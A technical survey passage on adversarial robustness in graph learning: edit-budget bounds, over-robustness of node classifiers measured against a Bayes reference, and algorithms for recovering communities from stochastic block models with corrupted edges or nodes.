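This result limits the robust share of all graphs, whereas the counting bound limits the robust share of each class. If 10% of all graphs are robust, they could make up 20% of a class that holds half of the probability, or all of a class that holds 10%. The result also applies to error regions. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of these graphs, then by Freedman's inequality, 99% of them are within 560 flips (6.6% of the edges) of an error.

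### Graphs whose edges depend on one another

In most real networks, two nodes with a common neighbour are more likely to be linked. In *Product Measure Approximation of Symmetric Graph Properties*, Achlioptas and Siminelakis (2015) ask when a random graph from a given set, such as the graphs with exactly m edges, behaves almost as if its edges were independent.

Such an approximation can be used to compare probabilities. *Trees in Random Sparse Graphs with a Given Degree Sequence* (2014) considers random graphs in which every event is at most e^K times as likely as in a graph with independent edges. Under this condition, the Freedman bound still holds after adding K to the logarithms of the probabilities. In the example with 8,430 edges, the budget for 99% of graphs rises from 372 flips to 928 for K = 10, and to about 2,700 (32% of the edges) for K = 100. K has the same role as the maximum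 density in the unit-cube bound, and a large value of either makes the result useless.

Real networks probably require a large K. With independent edges, a graph with an average degree of 6 contains about 36 triangles, whatever its size. Suppose a more realistic model typically produces 1,000 triangles. The most likely way to get that many from independent edges is for about 19 nodes to all be connected to each other, which has a probability of roughly e^(−900). K must therefore be at least about 900, which makes the budget about as large as the number of edges.

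Some random graphs with dependent edges also have strong bounds. One model fixes the degree of every node in advance, gives each node that many half-edges and pairs the half-edges at random. A switching removes two edges and reconnects their four ends differently, so it preserves all degrees. *An old approach to the giant component problem* (2012) shows that a quantity that changes little under one switching stays close to its average. The same argument, applied to the distance from a set A, shows that about 387 switchings are enough to reach A from 99% of graphs with 8,430 edges, which replaces at most about 9% of the edges. However, the model allows self-loops and repeated edges, which most real datasets exclude.

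### Rewiring whole nodes

An attacker who controls an account in a social network can change all of that account's links at once, which suggests measuring a perturbation by the number of nodes whose links the attacker rewires. Research on community recovery also treats corrupted edges and corrupted nodes as separate problems, according to *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026).

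We can bound this distance by building the random graph one node at a time, drawing each new node's links to the earlier ones. The n groups of links are independent, and redrawing one group changes the number of nodes to rewire by at most 1. The variance of that number is therefore at most n/4, whatever the edge probabilities. For 2,810 nodes, McDiarmid's inequality (another concentration inequality for independent quantities) implies that rewiring 83 nodes (3%) is enough to move 90% of graphs into any set that has half of the probability.

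The argument also holds under one common form of dependence between edges. Suppose each node has a random hidden attribute, such as an age or an interest, and the chance of an edge depends on the attributes of both its nodes. The edges are no longer independent, but redrawing one node's attribute affects only that node's edges, so the budget of 83 nodes still applies.

But rewiring a node can be a large change. In a sparse graph, the attacker could turn a node with six links into a hub with thousands. In a dense graph with 100 nodes, rewiring one node can add or remove about 50 edges, enough to change the edge-count rule's output for about 84% of graphs.

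The order √n is correct for classifiers that may use the node numbering. One such classifier checks whether a majority of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on have an edge. Rewiring one node changes the number of pairs with an edge by at most 1, so reversing the majority typically requires rewiring a number of nodes proportional to √n. The derivation does not show whether a classifier that ignores the numbering can do as well.

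### Properties that the bounds describe poorly

Connectivity can depend on one edge, so an attacker needs far fewer flips than √N, or even than the square root of the number of edges. Among random graphs with 2,810 nodes, independent edges and an average degree of 7.9, about 37% are connected. Nearly all of these have a node with only one edge, so deleting that edge disconnects the graph. Another 37% are disconnected only because one node is isolated, and adding an edge to that node would connect the graph. One flip therefore changes the correct answer for roughly three graphs in four.

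A classifier that follows these changes is correct, but it counts as fragile under the counting bound because the bound doesn't use the true labels.

Protecting a few pairs of nodes does not remove this sensitivity. *Decision Tree Complexity versus Block Sensitivity and Degree* (2022) considers every graph property that holds for some graphs on n nodes but not all. It proves that, for each such property, some graph has a number of separate groups of node pairs proportional to n, and flipping all the pairs in any one group changes the answer. To secure the answer for that graph, a defender would have to protect at least one pair in every group. The result covers one worst-case graph for each property, not typical graphs.

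Leaving a class can take far fewer changes than entering it. For example, adding one edge between two nodes with a common neighbour takes a graph out of the triangle-free class, but removing every triangle from a large random graph requires changing about a quarter of all node pairs. Splitting the nodes into two halves and deleting all edges within each half is a good way to do this. For 1,000 nodes it takes about 120,000 flips, compared with the counting bound's 1,062. The packing argument from the image bound shows that a typical graph must differ from every triangle-free graph in at least about 11% of all pairs, because only about 2^(N/2) of the 2^N graphs are triangle-free.

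A class's rarity alone does not determine this distance. Symmetric graphs, which look the same after some renumbering of their nodes, make up only about n²/2^n of all graphs with n nodes. Yet *Robustness of graph properties* (2016) reports that about 2nq(1−q) edge changes make a random graph with edge probability q symmetric. For q = ½ and 1,000 nodes, that is about 500 flips, enough to give two nodes the same neighbours. Edge density also matters. A sparse random graph with an average degree of 6 has about 36 triangles, so deleting at most one edge per triangle makes it triangle-free.

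A graph property is hereditary if deleting nodes cannot destroy it. *Very large graphs* (2009) presents a theorem by Alon and Stav that, for every hereditary property, a random graph of some density is approximately as far from the property as any graph can be. This result depends on ignoring the numbering of the nodes. *Ordered Graph Limits and Their Applications* (2018) gives a property of graphs with ordered nodes for which the farthest graph needs changes to nearly half of all node pairs, substantially more than a random graph of any density.

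Well-separated families of graphs allow robust classification far beyond the counting bound. For example, two random graphs on the same 100 numbered nodes differ in about 2,475 node pairs. Suppose each class consists of copies of one of these graphs, with each pair flipped independently with probability 1%. Two members of the same class then differ in about 98 pairs, while members of different classes still differ in about 2,475. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearer of two training graphs, one from each class, typically withstands nearly 1,200 flips.

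This classifier relies on fixed numbering, but a simpler rule works without it. Suppose each pair of nodes has an edge with probability 5% in one class and 20% in the other. Graphs in the two classes then have about 248 and 990 edges on average, so a classifier can tell them apart by whether a graph has more or fewer than 619 edges. On more than 99% of graphs, it withstands 280 flips, more than a typical graph from the sparse class has edges. With edge probabilities of 5% and 6%, by contrast, 32 changes were enough to merge most pairs of graphs.

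Neither example contradicts the theorem. Most possible graphs lie near the classifier's boundary, but the graphs in the data do not. As with localised image classes, whether a robust classifier exists depends on the distance between the classes.

### Other distances between graphs

Counting flips treats every node pair as equally important. Osselin, Kenlay and Dong argue in *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification* (2023) that this can make a classifier look less robust than it is. A single limit on total flips lets the attacker use them all on the pairs that determine the label, such as a few crucial bonds in a molecule. Their method divides the pairs into regions, for example by using chemical knowledge, and limits the flips in each region separately.

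*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) instead lets the user set a weight for each kind of edit, which determines how much that edit counts toward the budget. The variance argument adapts to unequal weights. If flipping a pair has weight w in either direction, that pair contributes w²q(1−q) to V. Giving the crucial pairs a high weight therefore raises the budget that the bound requires.

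The argument fails if some edits are impossible. Suppose an attacker can delete edges but not add them, and a classifier labels graphs by whether they have fewer than a certain number of edges. The attacker cannot change the label of any graph below the threshold, even if half of all graphs are at or above it. A classifier that uses only node pairs that the attacker cannot edit is also perfectly robust, although those pairs may not contain enough information to determine the right label.

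The distance between two graphs could also be defined as the smallest number of flips that makes them identical when the nodes of one may be renumbered. For a classifier that ignores numbering, this doesn't change the number of flips needed to reach a given label. If a renumbered copy of a graph is k flips away, that copy has the same label as the graph itself, so the ordinary distance to that label is also at most k.

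Distances based on samples can compare graphs of different sizes. *Learning on Random Balls is Sufficient for Estimating (Some) Graph Parameters* (Maehara and NT, 2021) draws random nodes, follows random links from them, and records the small graph that results. Two graphs are close if such samples look alike, with small samples counting more than large ones. Adding δn edges at random to a graph on n nodes changes this distance by at most the order of 1/log(1/δ). Halving this bound requires squaring δ. For example, ignoring the unknown constant, reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% lowers the bound from 0.22 to 0.11.

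This guarantee covers only random additions. Maehara and NT warn that deliberate changes can move a graph farther, especially if it has a hub. They also show that the properties a fixed number of samples can estimate are exactly those that vary continuously with this distance, such as triangle density. Connectivity does not vary continuously, so two graphs can be arbitrarily close even when only one is connected. No classifier can therefore be both robust to such small changes and right about connectivity on every graph.

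The cut distance is even less sensitive to individual edges. It compares how many edges two graphs have between every two groups of nodes and divides the largest difference by n². Two large random graphs with the same edge probability q are very close by this measure, although at q = ½ they differ in about half of all node pairs. A few edge flips always count as a small change, but so do many large rearrangements. The cut distance is also uninformative for sparse graphs, because dividing by n² puts them all close to the empty graph.

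## Classifying single nodes when an edge change can alter the true label

A budget that is small for a whole graph can be very large for one of its nodes. The budget of 290 flips derived from Freedman's inequality for the last section's sparse graphs is only 3.4% of the edges, but it is enough to delete and replace every link of about two dozen nodes. Budgets used in experiments have the same problem. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that a common budget of 5% of the edges allows 263 changes anywhere in the Cora citation network, where an average paper has about four links.

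Applying the same bound to one node's links does not help. If a new node's links form independently and average 3.9 in number, Freedman's inequality gives a budget of about seven changes for 90% of cases. Seven changes can replace nearly all of an average node's links, so it is unsurprising that they can change its label.

### Three edits to one node

A small calculation shows how few links a label can depend on. Suppose a stochastic block model has two communities, A and B, of 500 nodes each, and we know which nodes belong to which. A new node is equally likely to belong to either. It links to each node in its own community with probability p = 0.63% and to each node in the other with probability q = 0.15%. (Gosch and colleagues chose these rates to match the average numbers of same-topic and other-topic links in Cora.) The node has no informative features. If it has a links to A and b links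 to B, the odds that it belongs to A are

[ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ]^(a − b) = 4.22^(a − b).

With three neighbours in A and one in B, the odds are 17.8 to 1. Each edit against A divides them by 4.22.

| Edits | Links to A | Links to B | Probability that the node belongs to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 94.7% |
| Delete a link to A | 2 | 1 | 80.8% |
| Delete another link to A | 1 | 1 | 50% |
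| Add a link to B | 1 | 2 | 19.2% |

Deleting a link to A and adding a link to B have the same effect on the odds. Gosch and colleagues prove that no other edits to the node's links can change its most likely class in fewer steps. Their proof also covers nodes with features, because a node's features multiply the odds by a factor that its links do not affect.

After the third edit, the node looks like a member of B. A classifier that still labels it A would misclassify about 81% of the unaltered nodes that have one link to A and two to B. A classifier meant to be accurate on ordinary nodes should therefore change its prediction after this edit.

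Whether changing the answer counts as a failure depends on the definition. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the original community remains the correct label. A classifier that follows the majority of a node's neighbours then has an error rate of about 11% with no attack, 25% if an attacker can make one edit to each node's links, and 44% with two edits. (These figures assume that it gives every tied node the same label.) But this classifier always chooses a most likely community for the links it sees, so if the most likely community counts as the truth, it makes no mistakes, with or without an attack.

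### From budgets to a reference classifier

Early attacks on node classifiers did not settle whether changing edges also changed the target node's true label. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack, which attacks one target node at a time. Nettack first trains a simplified graph convolutional network (GCN) without the non-linear step. It scores every permitted edit by how far it pushes the target towards a wrong class, makes the highest-scoring edit, and repeats until it has used up the edit budget. The researchers then train the real model on the altered graph.

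A budget alone might permit conspicuous changes, so Nettack also rejects edits that noticeably alter the distribution of node degrees across the graph. The test is strict enough to reject 95% of pairs of degree lists drawn from the same distribution. A separate rule allows a node to gain a feature only if that feature often occurs with the ones the node already has.

However, labels can change even when every node keeps its degree. Gosch and colleagues show this by swapping the endpoints of one link within A and one within B, so that both links run between the communities and all degrees stay the same. Repeating the swap turns a graph in which most links join nodes of the same class into one in which most links join nodes of different classes. In simulations, adding Nettack's degree test made almost no difference to how often models kept an answer that was no longer the most likely one.

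Gosch and colleagues instead compare the classifier f with a reference classifier g, which stands in for the truth. Both definitions start from a node that f and g label alike on the unaltered graph:

- A perturbed graph is *adversarial* if g keeps its label and f changes its own.
- A perturbed graph is *over-robust* if g changes its label and f keeps its own.

With two classes, these are exactly the new mistakes that a perturbation can cause under the error-region definition, where g is the true labelling. In the two-bit example from the first section, the change from 11 to 10 is adversarial and the change from 00 to 10 is over-robust.

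Both definitions are necessary because a classifier that gives every node the same label has no adversarial examples but is over-robust wherever an edit changes the reference label. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on images used reference classifiers and discussed excessive robustness. Their contribution is to apply both ideas to graphs, where people can't check a perturbed input by looking at it.

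### How often the most likely class changes

The experiments use the contextual stochastic block model, which adds node features to the communities. The model assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability, draws its 21 features from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the class, and then draws the links. K is the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. Because the rule that generates the data is known, Gosch and colleagues can compute the Bayes classifier exactly and use it as g. This classifier uses the new node's features, its links and the known classes of all other nodes.

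The experiments used 10 training graphs of 1,000 nodes for each of eight values of K and added 1,000 new nodes to each graph, one at a time. At K = 0.5, the Bayes classifier is 59.0% accurate using features alone and 90.3% accurate using both features and links. At K = 5, it is 99.3% accurate using features alone. By a calculation not in the paper, a typical node's features carry as much weight as a third of a link at K = 1, three links at K = 3 and nearly nine links at K = 5.

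Common budgets for edge changes were tested by linking each new node to a set number of nodes from the other class and checking whether the Bayes classifier's prediction changed.

| Links added to the node | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
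| 4 | 73.0% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as the node already has | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than it already has | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At K = 1, adding three links changes the most likely class of nearly half the nodes. A classifier that keeps its prediction under any change of three links would therefore assign many nodes a class that is no longer the most likely.

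The percentages are shares of nodes, based on only one perturbed graph per node for each budget. They do not measure the share of all permitted graphs that change the class, which could be much lower because many edits of the same size, such as adding links to the node's own class, leave its most likely class unchanged. But a guarantee for a budget has to cover every permitted graph, so it is undesirable for a node if even one of those graphs changes the node's most likely class.

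### Over-robust models and label propagation

Gosch and colleagues measure over-robustness by counting the edits a model withstands, relative to the node's degree, and calculating what share of them come after the Bayes classifier's prediction changes. In the three-edit example, suppose the budget is four edits and the model doesn't use links. It withstands all four edits, but only the first two leave the original class at least as likely as the other, so half of its measured robustness is over-robustness.

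The next table gives results for K = 0.5 with a budget equal to each node's degree. The weak attack links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. GraphSAGE and GAT are two other GNN designs.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Over-robustness, weak attack | Over-robustness, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores links | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% |
| GCN | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% |
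| GraphSAGE | 70.6% | 32.3% | 17.7% |
| GAT | 77.6% | 29.2% | 15.1% |
| Label propagation | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% |

Under the weak attack, the GNNs are nearly as over-robust as the network that ignores links. Under Nettack, which searches for the most damaging edits, many predictions fail before the most likely class changes, so the measured over-robustness is lower. A model can therefore change its prediction after one well-chosen link edit but keep it after several others that should change it. At K = 2, where the GCN is 90.8% accurate, its over-robustness is 14.1% under the weak attack and 0.8% under Nettack.

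Label propagation gives each node a starting score for each class, set by the node's label if that is known. In each round, a node's new score is a weighted average of its neighbours' scores and its own starting score. The combined model uses the GCN's predictions as the starting scores of nodes without known labels. Adding label propagation cuts the GCN's over-robustness by about a third under the weak attack and by two thirds under Nettack. It also raises accuracy by almost 15 percentage points at K = 0.5. When K is 3 or more, the GCN loses about one point of accuracy in Gosch and colleagues' results, although they conclude that label propagation does not reduce accuracy.

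Much of the GNNs' over-robustness may come from missing information. The Bayes classifier uses the class of every neighbour, whereas the GNNs use only the neighbours' features. The weak attack connects the target to nodes from the other class with similar features, so the new neighbours can appear to support a GNN's original prediction. Label propagation supplies the missing classes. The GNNs' low accuracy at K = 0.5 fits this explanation, since label propagation alone is far more accurate there without using any features.

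Over-robustness can also distort comparisons between models. Under an attack that adds random links to the other class, label propagation appears least robust by the usual count, but it is the most robust for K up to 0.5 if the count stops when the most likely class changes. The two counts give similar rankings when the attack is strong, which is reassuring for studies of real graphs that use strong attacks.

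A classifier that ignores links is perfectly robust only to changes in the links. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the same kind of random graph to study attackers who change training labels. When the attacker could change only a small share of the labels, the network that ignores links was the least robust model in the study, and using the graph made GNNs more robust.

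### No conflict between robustness and accuracy for a new node

Gosch and colleagues also prove that robustness, as they define it, does not conflict with accuracy. The theorem concerns one node newly added to a fully labelled graph. Let E(f) be the classifier's ordinary error rate on such nodes. Let A(f) be the probability that the new node has an adversarial example within the budget, and O(f) the probability that it has an over-robust one. Training then means minimising

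E(f) + λ₁A(f) + λ₂O(f),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights of zero or more. If the reference g is a Bayes classifier, and the models to choose from include a Bayes classifier, then every model that minimises this sum is a Bayes classifier. However much weight training gives to robustness, it costs no accuracy.

The proof compares a candidate f with the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more likely class. If f disagrees with it on a set of graphs with positive probability, f therefore has a strictly higher ordinary error rate. The Bayes classifier also has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because it always agrees with g. Since A(f) and O(f) cannot be negative, the total for f is strictly higher, and f cannot be a minimiser.

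The proof assumes that exact ties between the classes have probability zero. Continuous features guarantee this in the contextual model, but the assumption fails in the featureless model with equal communities, where about one node in ten has as many links to A as to B. Two Bayes classifiers can break these ties differently, and each then makes mistakes when judged against the other. The problem disappears if g itself is one of the candidate models.

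The perturbed graphs must also be possible under the data model, because the Bayes classifier is defined by probabilities and is undefined for a graph that could never occur. The contextual block model meets this condition because it gives every set of links a nonzero probability.

Minimising A(f) and O(f) without also minimising E(f) would not work. A classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes answer has an error rate about as high as possible, but it has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both are defined only where the classifier agrees with g on the unaltered graph.

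The theorem follows almost directly from defining robustness as agreement with the Bayes classifier, which is also the most accurate classifier. The same definition removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness in Tsipras and colleagues' construction, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. The theorem does not show that training can find the Bayes classifier or that a given type of GNN can represent it. Gosch and colleagues leave the second question open, and the GNNs in their experiments do not take the neighbours' known classes as input. The theorem also does not cover the harder task of recovering all the labels at once.

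It also matters that the node is new. On benchmarks such as Cora, the test nodes are usually already in the graph during training. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler et al., 2023) shows that a model can then become perfectly robust, without losing accuracy, by storing the original graph and using it in place of any graph it receives later. In an experiment on Cora, a flexible GNN came close to this after training on predictions made from the unaltered graph. A model that ignores edits in this way is over-robust, by the definitions above, whenever an edit changes a node's most likely class.

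### Real graphs, where the truth may not follow the links

The data model behind a real graph is unknown, so nobody can compute its Bayes classifier. Gosch and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence. On Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, they took papers that a GCN labelled correctly and added links from each one to papers on a single other topic. Half of the papers that started with one link kept their predicted label after more than ten additions. With few training labels, papers that started with one link withstood more than 40 additions on average in every dataset tested. However, that average uses the topic that required the most links for each paper, and an attacker would choose the one that required the fewest. Adding label propagation reduced this resistance considerably and lowered accuracy on Cora-ML in the fully labelled setting only from 87.1% to 86.7%.

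These results resemble the simulations but do not establish over-robustness. The words in a paper may be strong evidence of its topic, in which case a good classifier should resist many misleading links. In the simulated graphs with K = 5, a typical node's features carry the weight of nearly nine links. By the same calculation, its most likely class changes only after about 11 edits, so a classifier would be correct to resist ten misleading links.

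Changing a node's edges may also leave its true class unchanged. For example, a paper about neural networks is still about neural networks if it cites ten biology papers. Even in the block model, a node's class is set first and its links are generated from it, so a later edit changes the evidence about the class but not the class itself. When Gosch and colleagues write of changed "ground-truth labels", they mean that another class has become more likely under the model of unaltered graphs.

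Whether a classifier should change its answer therefore depends on why the links changed. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a genuine social media account and tries to stay undetected. The new links are real evidence of a new owner, and an over-robust classifier would miss the change. But if a fraudster befriends honest users to look honest, the account is still fraudulent, so the classifier should keep the original label despite the new links. The Bayes classifier in the experiments has no protection against this because its data model contains no attackers. Resisting the fraudster's links would mean making more errors on honest users who happen to have similar links.

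Later work has adopted only part of this approach. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues designed an attack that limits the changes at each node as well as in the whole graph, so that it cannot rewire entire neighbourhoods. *AHSG* (2024) goes beyond counting edits by limiting how far an attack can move a graph's latent representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from it. It assumes that these numbers capture the graph's meaning. This is doubtful, because the representations of an over-robust network might hardly move when the most likely class changes.

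Other recent studies measure only the size of the edit or its effect on the model. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) looks for the edge additions and deletions that most change a network's internal representations, without checking whether the correct label has changed. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) treats a small change in the graph's homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to be linked, as a formal guarantee that an attack is stealthy. But three edits affect less than 0.1% of the links in a graph the size of Cora, and they can reverse a node's most likely class, as the block-model example shows. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, also defines an attack by its budget alone, though it cautions that real attackers may not be able to change whichever edges they choose.

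## Recovering communities from a graph with corrupted edges

Community recovery means inferring every node's label at once, using only the edges. The classifiers in the last section could also use node features, and some used the known classes of other nodes. Even with less information, an algorithm for the two-community stochastic block model stays close to the best possible accuracy after an attacker changes a constant fraction of the edges.

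### The model and its threshold

Each of n nodes receives a label, +1 or −1, at random. An edge joins two nodes with probability (1 + λ)d/n if their labels match and (1 − λ)d/n if they differ. The average node has d edges, and each of its neighbours shares its label with probability (1 + λ)/2. The graph is sparse because d stays fixed as n grows. The edge probabilities that Gosch and colleagues matched to Cora correspond to d = 3.9 and λ = 0.62.

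The usual score is the overlap between the true labels σ and the estimated labels σ̂:

overlap = (1/n) · |Σ σ_v σ̂_v|.

The absolute value is needed because the graph does not show which community is called +1. Random guessing gives an overlap near 0, and an overlap of 0.5 means 75% of the labels are right, after swapping the two names if necessary.

Weak recovery means keeping the overlap above some positive constant as n grows. Efficient algorithms achieve it when dλ² > 1, and no algorithm can achieve it when dλ² < 1, however long it runs. The value dλ² = 1 is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

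A rough calculation gives the threshold dλ² = 1. About d^ℓ nodes lie ℓ steps from a given node, and each step multiplies the correlation between labels by λ. The sum of the labels ℓ steps away is therefore shifted towards the given node's label by about (dλ)^ℓ, while random variation in the sum is about d^(ℓ/2). The ratio of signal to noise is (dλ²)^(ℓ/2), which grows with ℓ when dλ² is above 1 and shrinks towards zero when it is below 1. For d = 3, λ has to exceed 0.577, so neighbours must share a label at least 79% of the time. With the Cora rates, dλ² is about 1.48.

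Let OPT be the highest overlap that any algorithm can reach on an unaltered graph as n grows. OPT is always below 1. For d = 3, about 6% of nodes, including the roughly 5% with no links, lie outside the giant component that contains most of the graph. An algorithm can only guess how the labels of those nodes relate to the rest, so OPT is at most 0.94 even if links never cross between communities.

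### Near-optimal accuracy under attack

Hopkins, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Robust Community Detection*, prove that an attacker with a small enough budget can barely lower this optimum. For every d and λ above the threshold and every ε > 0, there is an η > 0 such that their algorithm has an expected overlap of at least OPT − ε on large graphs, even if the attacker adds or deletes any ηn edges. The attacker may see the graph and the true labels before choosing the edits. The algorithm runs in time nearly linear in n.

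The theorem gives no formula for η, which depends on d, λ and ε and could be very small. The algorithm also uses constants that depend on d and λ, and the model has only two communities of about equal size.

### How the algorithm works

The starting point is the nonbacktracking matrix, which has a row and a column for each direction of each edge. An entry is 1 when the step u → v can be followed by v → w and w is not u. In a sparse random graph, the leading eigenvectors of the ordinary adjacency matrix mostly pick out nodes with unusually many links, because walks can bounce back and forth between such a node and its neighbours. Forbidding immediate returns removes this effect, so the second eigenvector of the nonbacktracking matrix reflects the communities, and signs taken from it already achieve weak recovery.

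This protects against the natural unevenness of random graphs but not against an attacker. When d = 3, the two largest eigenvalues are close to 3 and 3λ. An attacker can link six nodes to one another with at most 15 edits in a graph of any size, which creates an eigenvalue of at least 4. The eigenvector for the communities then ranks third instead of second. An algorithm could check more eigenvectors, but the attacker could plant more clusters.

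A semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices that computers can solve efficiently, protects against planted clusters. Hopkins and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified symmetric matrix M, whose top eigenvector has n entries of size about 1/√n. The program maximises Σ M_ij x_i x_j over vectors x whose weight is spread over many nodes, which rules out a vector concentrated on six planted nodes. For a spread-out vector, changing one entry of M by 1 changes the sum by about 1/n, so ηn edits change it by about η. If the top eigenvalue is well separated from the others, any spread-out vector with a nearly maximal sum must still point close to the original eigenvector.

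The real nonbacktracking matrix is not symmetric, so the program uses a substitute based on the Bethe Hessian,

H(t) = I − tA + t²(D − I),

where A is the adjacency matrix, D holds the node degrees and t is a number chosen from d and λ. For λ > 0, H has two negative eigenvalues, one related to the communities and one that carries no information about them. Hopkins and colleagues add a correction that removes the uninformative one. Before that, they delete the edges of nodes with very high degree, which limits how much one corrupted node can distort the matrix.

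The last stage, belief propagation, turns a rough guess into a nearly optimal one. Each node repeatedly sends each neighbour a number m between −1 and 1, its current estimate of its own label. A node combines the messages it receives by multiplying the odds that its label is +1 by

(1 + λm)/(1 − λm)

for each one. With λ = 0.6, a neighbour that is certainly +1 multiplies the odds by 4, and one that is +1 with probability 75% (m = 0.5) multiplies them by only 1.86. When a node computes its message to a neighbour, it leaves out what that neighbour sent, so no estimate comes straight back to its source. On a tree, this procedure gives the exact probabilities, and most small neighbourhoods in a sparse random graph are trees.

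Belief propagation tolerates many random errors in its starting labels. Suppose each label at the boundary of a tree-shaped neighbourhood is wrong independently with the same probability, below one half. As the tree gets deeper, the accuracy at the centre approaches the same limit as with perfect labels. But if an adversary places the errors, even a vanishing share of them can make the output useless, and an arbitrary weak-recovery algorithm may make errors in such a pattern. Earlier optimal algorithms avoided this by splitting the graph to make the errors independent, but an attacker who edits edges can destroy that independence.

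Hopkins and colleagues solve the problem by showing that the eigenvector is local. Its entry for the step u → v is approximately proportional to the sum of the true labels at the ends of all nonbacktracking walks of some fixed length that begin with that step. The starting values at the edge of a node's neighbourhood therefore depend on separate branches of the tree farther out. Once the true labels at the edge are fixed, the errors in these starting values are independent, as the tree result requires. The argument also shows that belief propagation started from this eigenvector is optimal when there is no attacker, which had been an open question.

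Running belief propagation for only a fixed number of rounds limits the damage an edit can do to it directly, because after t rounds the edit can affect only nodes within about t steps. For d = 3 and t = 5, a typical node has about 364 nodes within five steps, counting itself, so an edited edge can affect up to about 730 answers through its two ends. By this crude count, keeping the affected share below 1% would allow only one edit per 73,000 nodes. The proof requires only that η be positive, and the true tolerance may be much higher.

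According to the paper, the language model GPT-6 Astra produced the corrected Bethe Hessian method in a single attempt, working from the researchers' earlier notes. An earlier, more technical proof of the same step was machine-checked in the proof language Lean. The paper uses the newer proof because it is shorter and easier for people to verify, so the Lean check does not cover the published argument.

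### From a few edges to whole nodes

According to Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions*, an attacker could break the algorithms that first reached the threshold with n^o(1) edge changes, a number that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, the number of nodes. A later spectral method tolerated on the order of n^0.001 corrupted nodes, but n^0.001 is only about 1.02 even when n is a billion.

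*Robust recovery for stochastic block models* (2021) raised the tolerable corruption to a constant fraction of edges for two communities anywhere above the threshold. *Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized* (2024) used the Bethe Hessian to extend this to any fixed number of communities. Both results guarantee only weak recovery, so the labels might be barely better than random guesses.

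An attacker who rewires a constant share of the nodes can change on the order of n² edges, but nodes with very high degrees are easy to find and remove. If the attacker instead corrupts a share μ of the nodes and gives each about d false edges, the number of changed edges is on the order of μdn. The analysis of the standard semidefinite program tolerates only about n√d changed edges, so when d is large, even a small μ exceeds this limit. Ding and colleagues (2023) still achieved weak recovery down to the threshold by searching for a large set of nodes whose edges among themselves behave like those of an uncorrupted graph.

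The share of corrupted nodes they can tolerate must shrink near the threshold. If an attacker isolates a random share μ of the nodes, the rest form a block model with average degree (1 − μ)d. With the Cora rates, isolating 32% of the nodes brings this model down to the threshold, and recovery becomes impossible.

Liu and Moitra (2022), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Community Detection*, aimed for high accuracy. Write a = d(1 + λ) and b = d(1 − λ), so that a node has on average a/2 neighbours in its own community and b/2 in the other. For two equal communities, their algorithm mislabels a share of at most about

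O(μ) + e^(−C/2), where C = (√a − √b)²,

when C is large. The second term is the best possible error without corruption, to leading order in the exponent.

The usual way to reach that error is to start from a rough labelling and give each node the label held by most of its neighbours. Liu and Moitra show how an attacker can defeat this method. Suppose a node has 605 neighbours in its own community and 500 in the other. C is then about 10, so the best possible error is around 0.7%. The attacker corrupts 10% of the nodes and reconnects all their links to random nodes in the opposite community, without giving any corrupted node an unusual degree. An ordinary node now has about 545 neighbours in its own community and 561 in the other, so a majority vote gets most labels wrong even if it starts from the true ones.

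Their algorithm therefore checks large groups of nodes instead of single neighbourhoods. Under the correct labelling, any large group has more links to nodes with the same label, and fewer to nodes with the other label, than expected by chance. A large mislabelled group fails this test even if a few nodes are corrupted. A semidefinite program finds the nodes responsible for the failure, and the algorithm flips their labels and repeats the process.

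*Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms* (Ding, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that achieves this kind of accuracy much closer to the threshold for k communities. On a scale where the threshold is k², the method needs a signal of order k² log k, compared with k^102 for Liu and Moitra's. For k = 10, ignoring constants, that is 230 instead of 10^102. The method matches the best error rate possible without corruption, e^(−C/k), only if the share of corrupted nodes is no larger than about e^(−C/k). It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can remove the factor of log k, even when no nodes are corrupted.

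| Result | What the attacker may corrupt | Signal required | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust recovery for stochastic block models* | Constant share of edges | Above the threshold, two communities | Better than guessing |
| *Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized* | Constant share of edges | Above the threshold, any fixed number of communities | Better than guessing |
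| Ding and colleagues (2023) | Constant share of nodes | Above the threshold, two communities | Better than guessing |
| Liu and Moitra | Constant share of nodes | Far above the threshold | Best error rate, plus a term proportional to the corrupted share |
| Ding and colleagues (2025) | Small share of nodes, depending on k | Within a factor of order log k of the threshold | Best error rate, plus a term proportional to the corrupted share |
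| Hopkins and colleagues | Constant share of edges | Above the threshold, two communities | Within any chosen ε of OPT |

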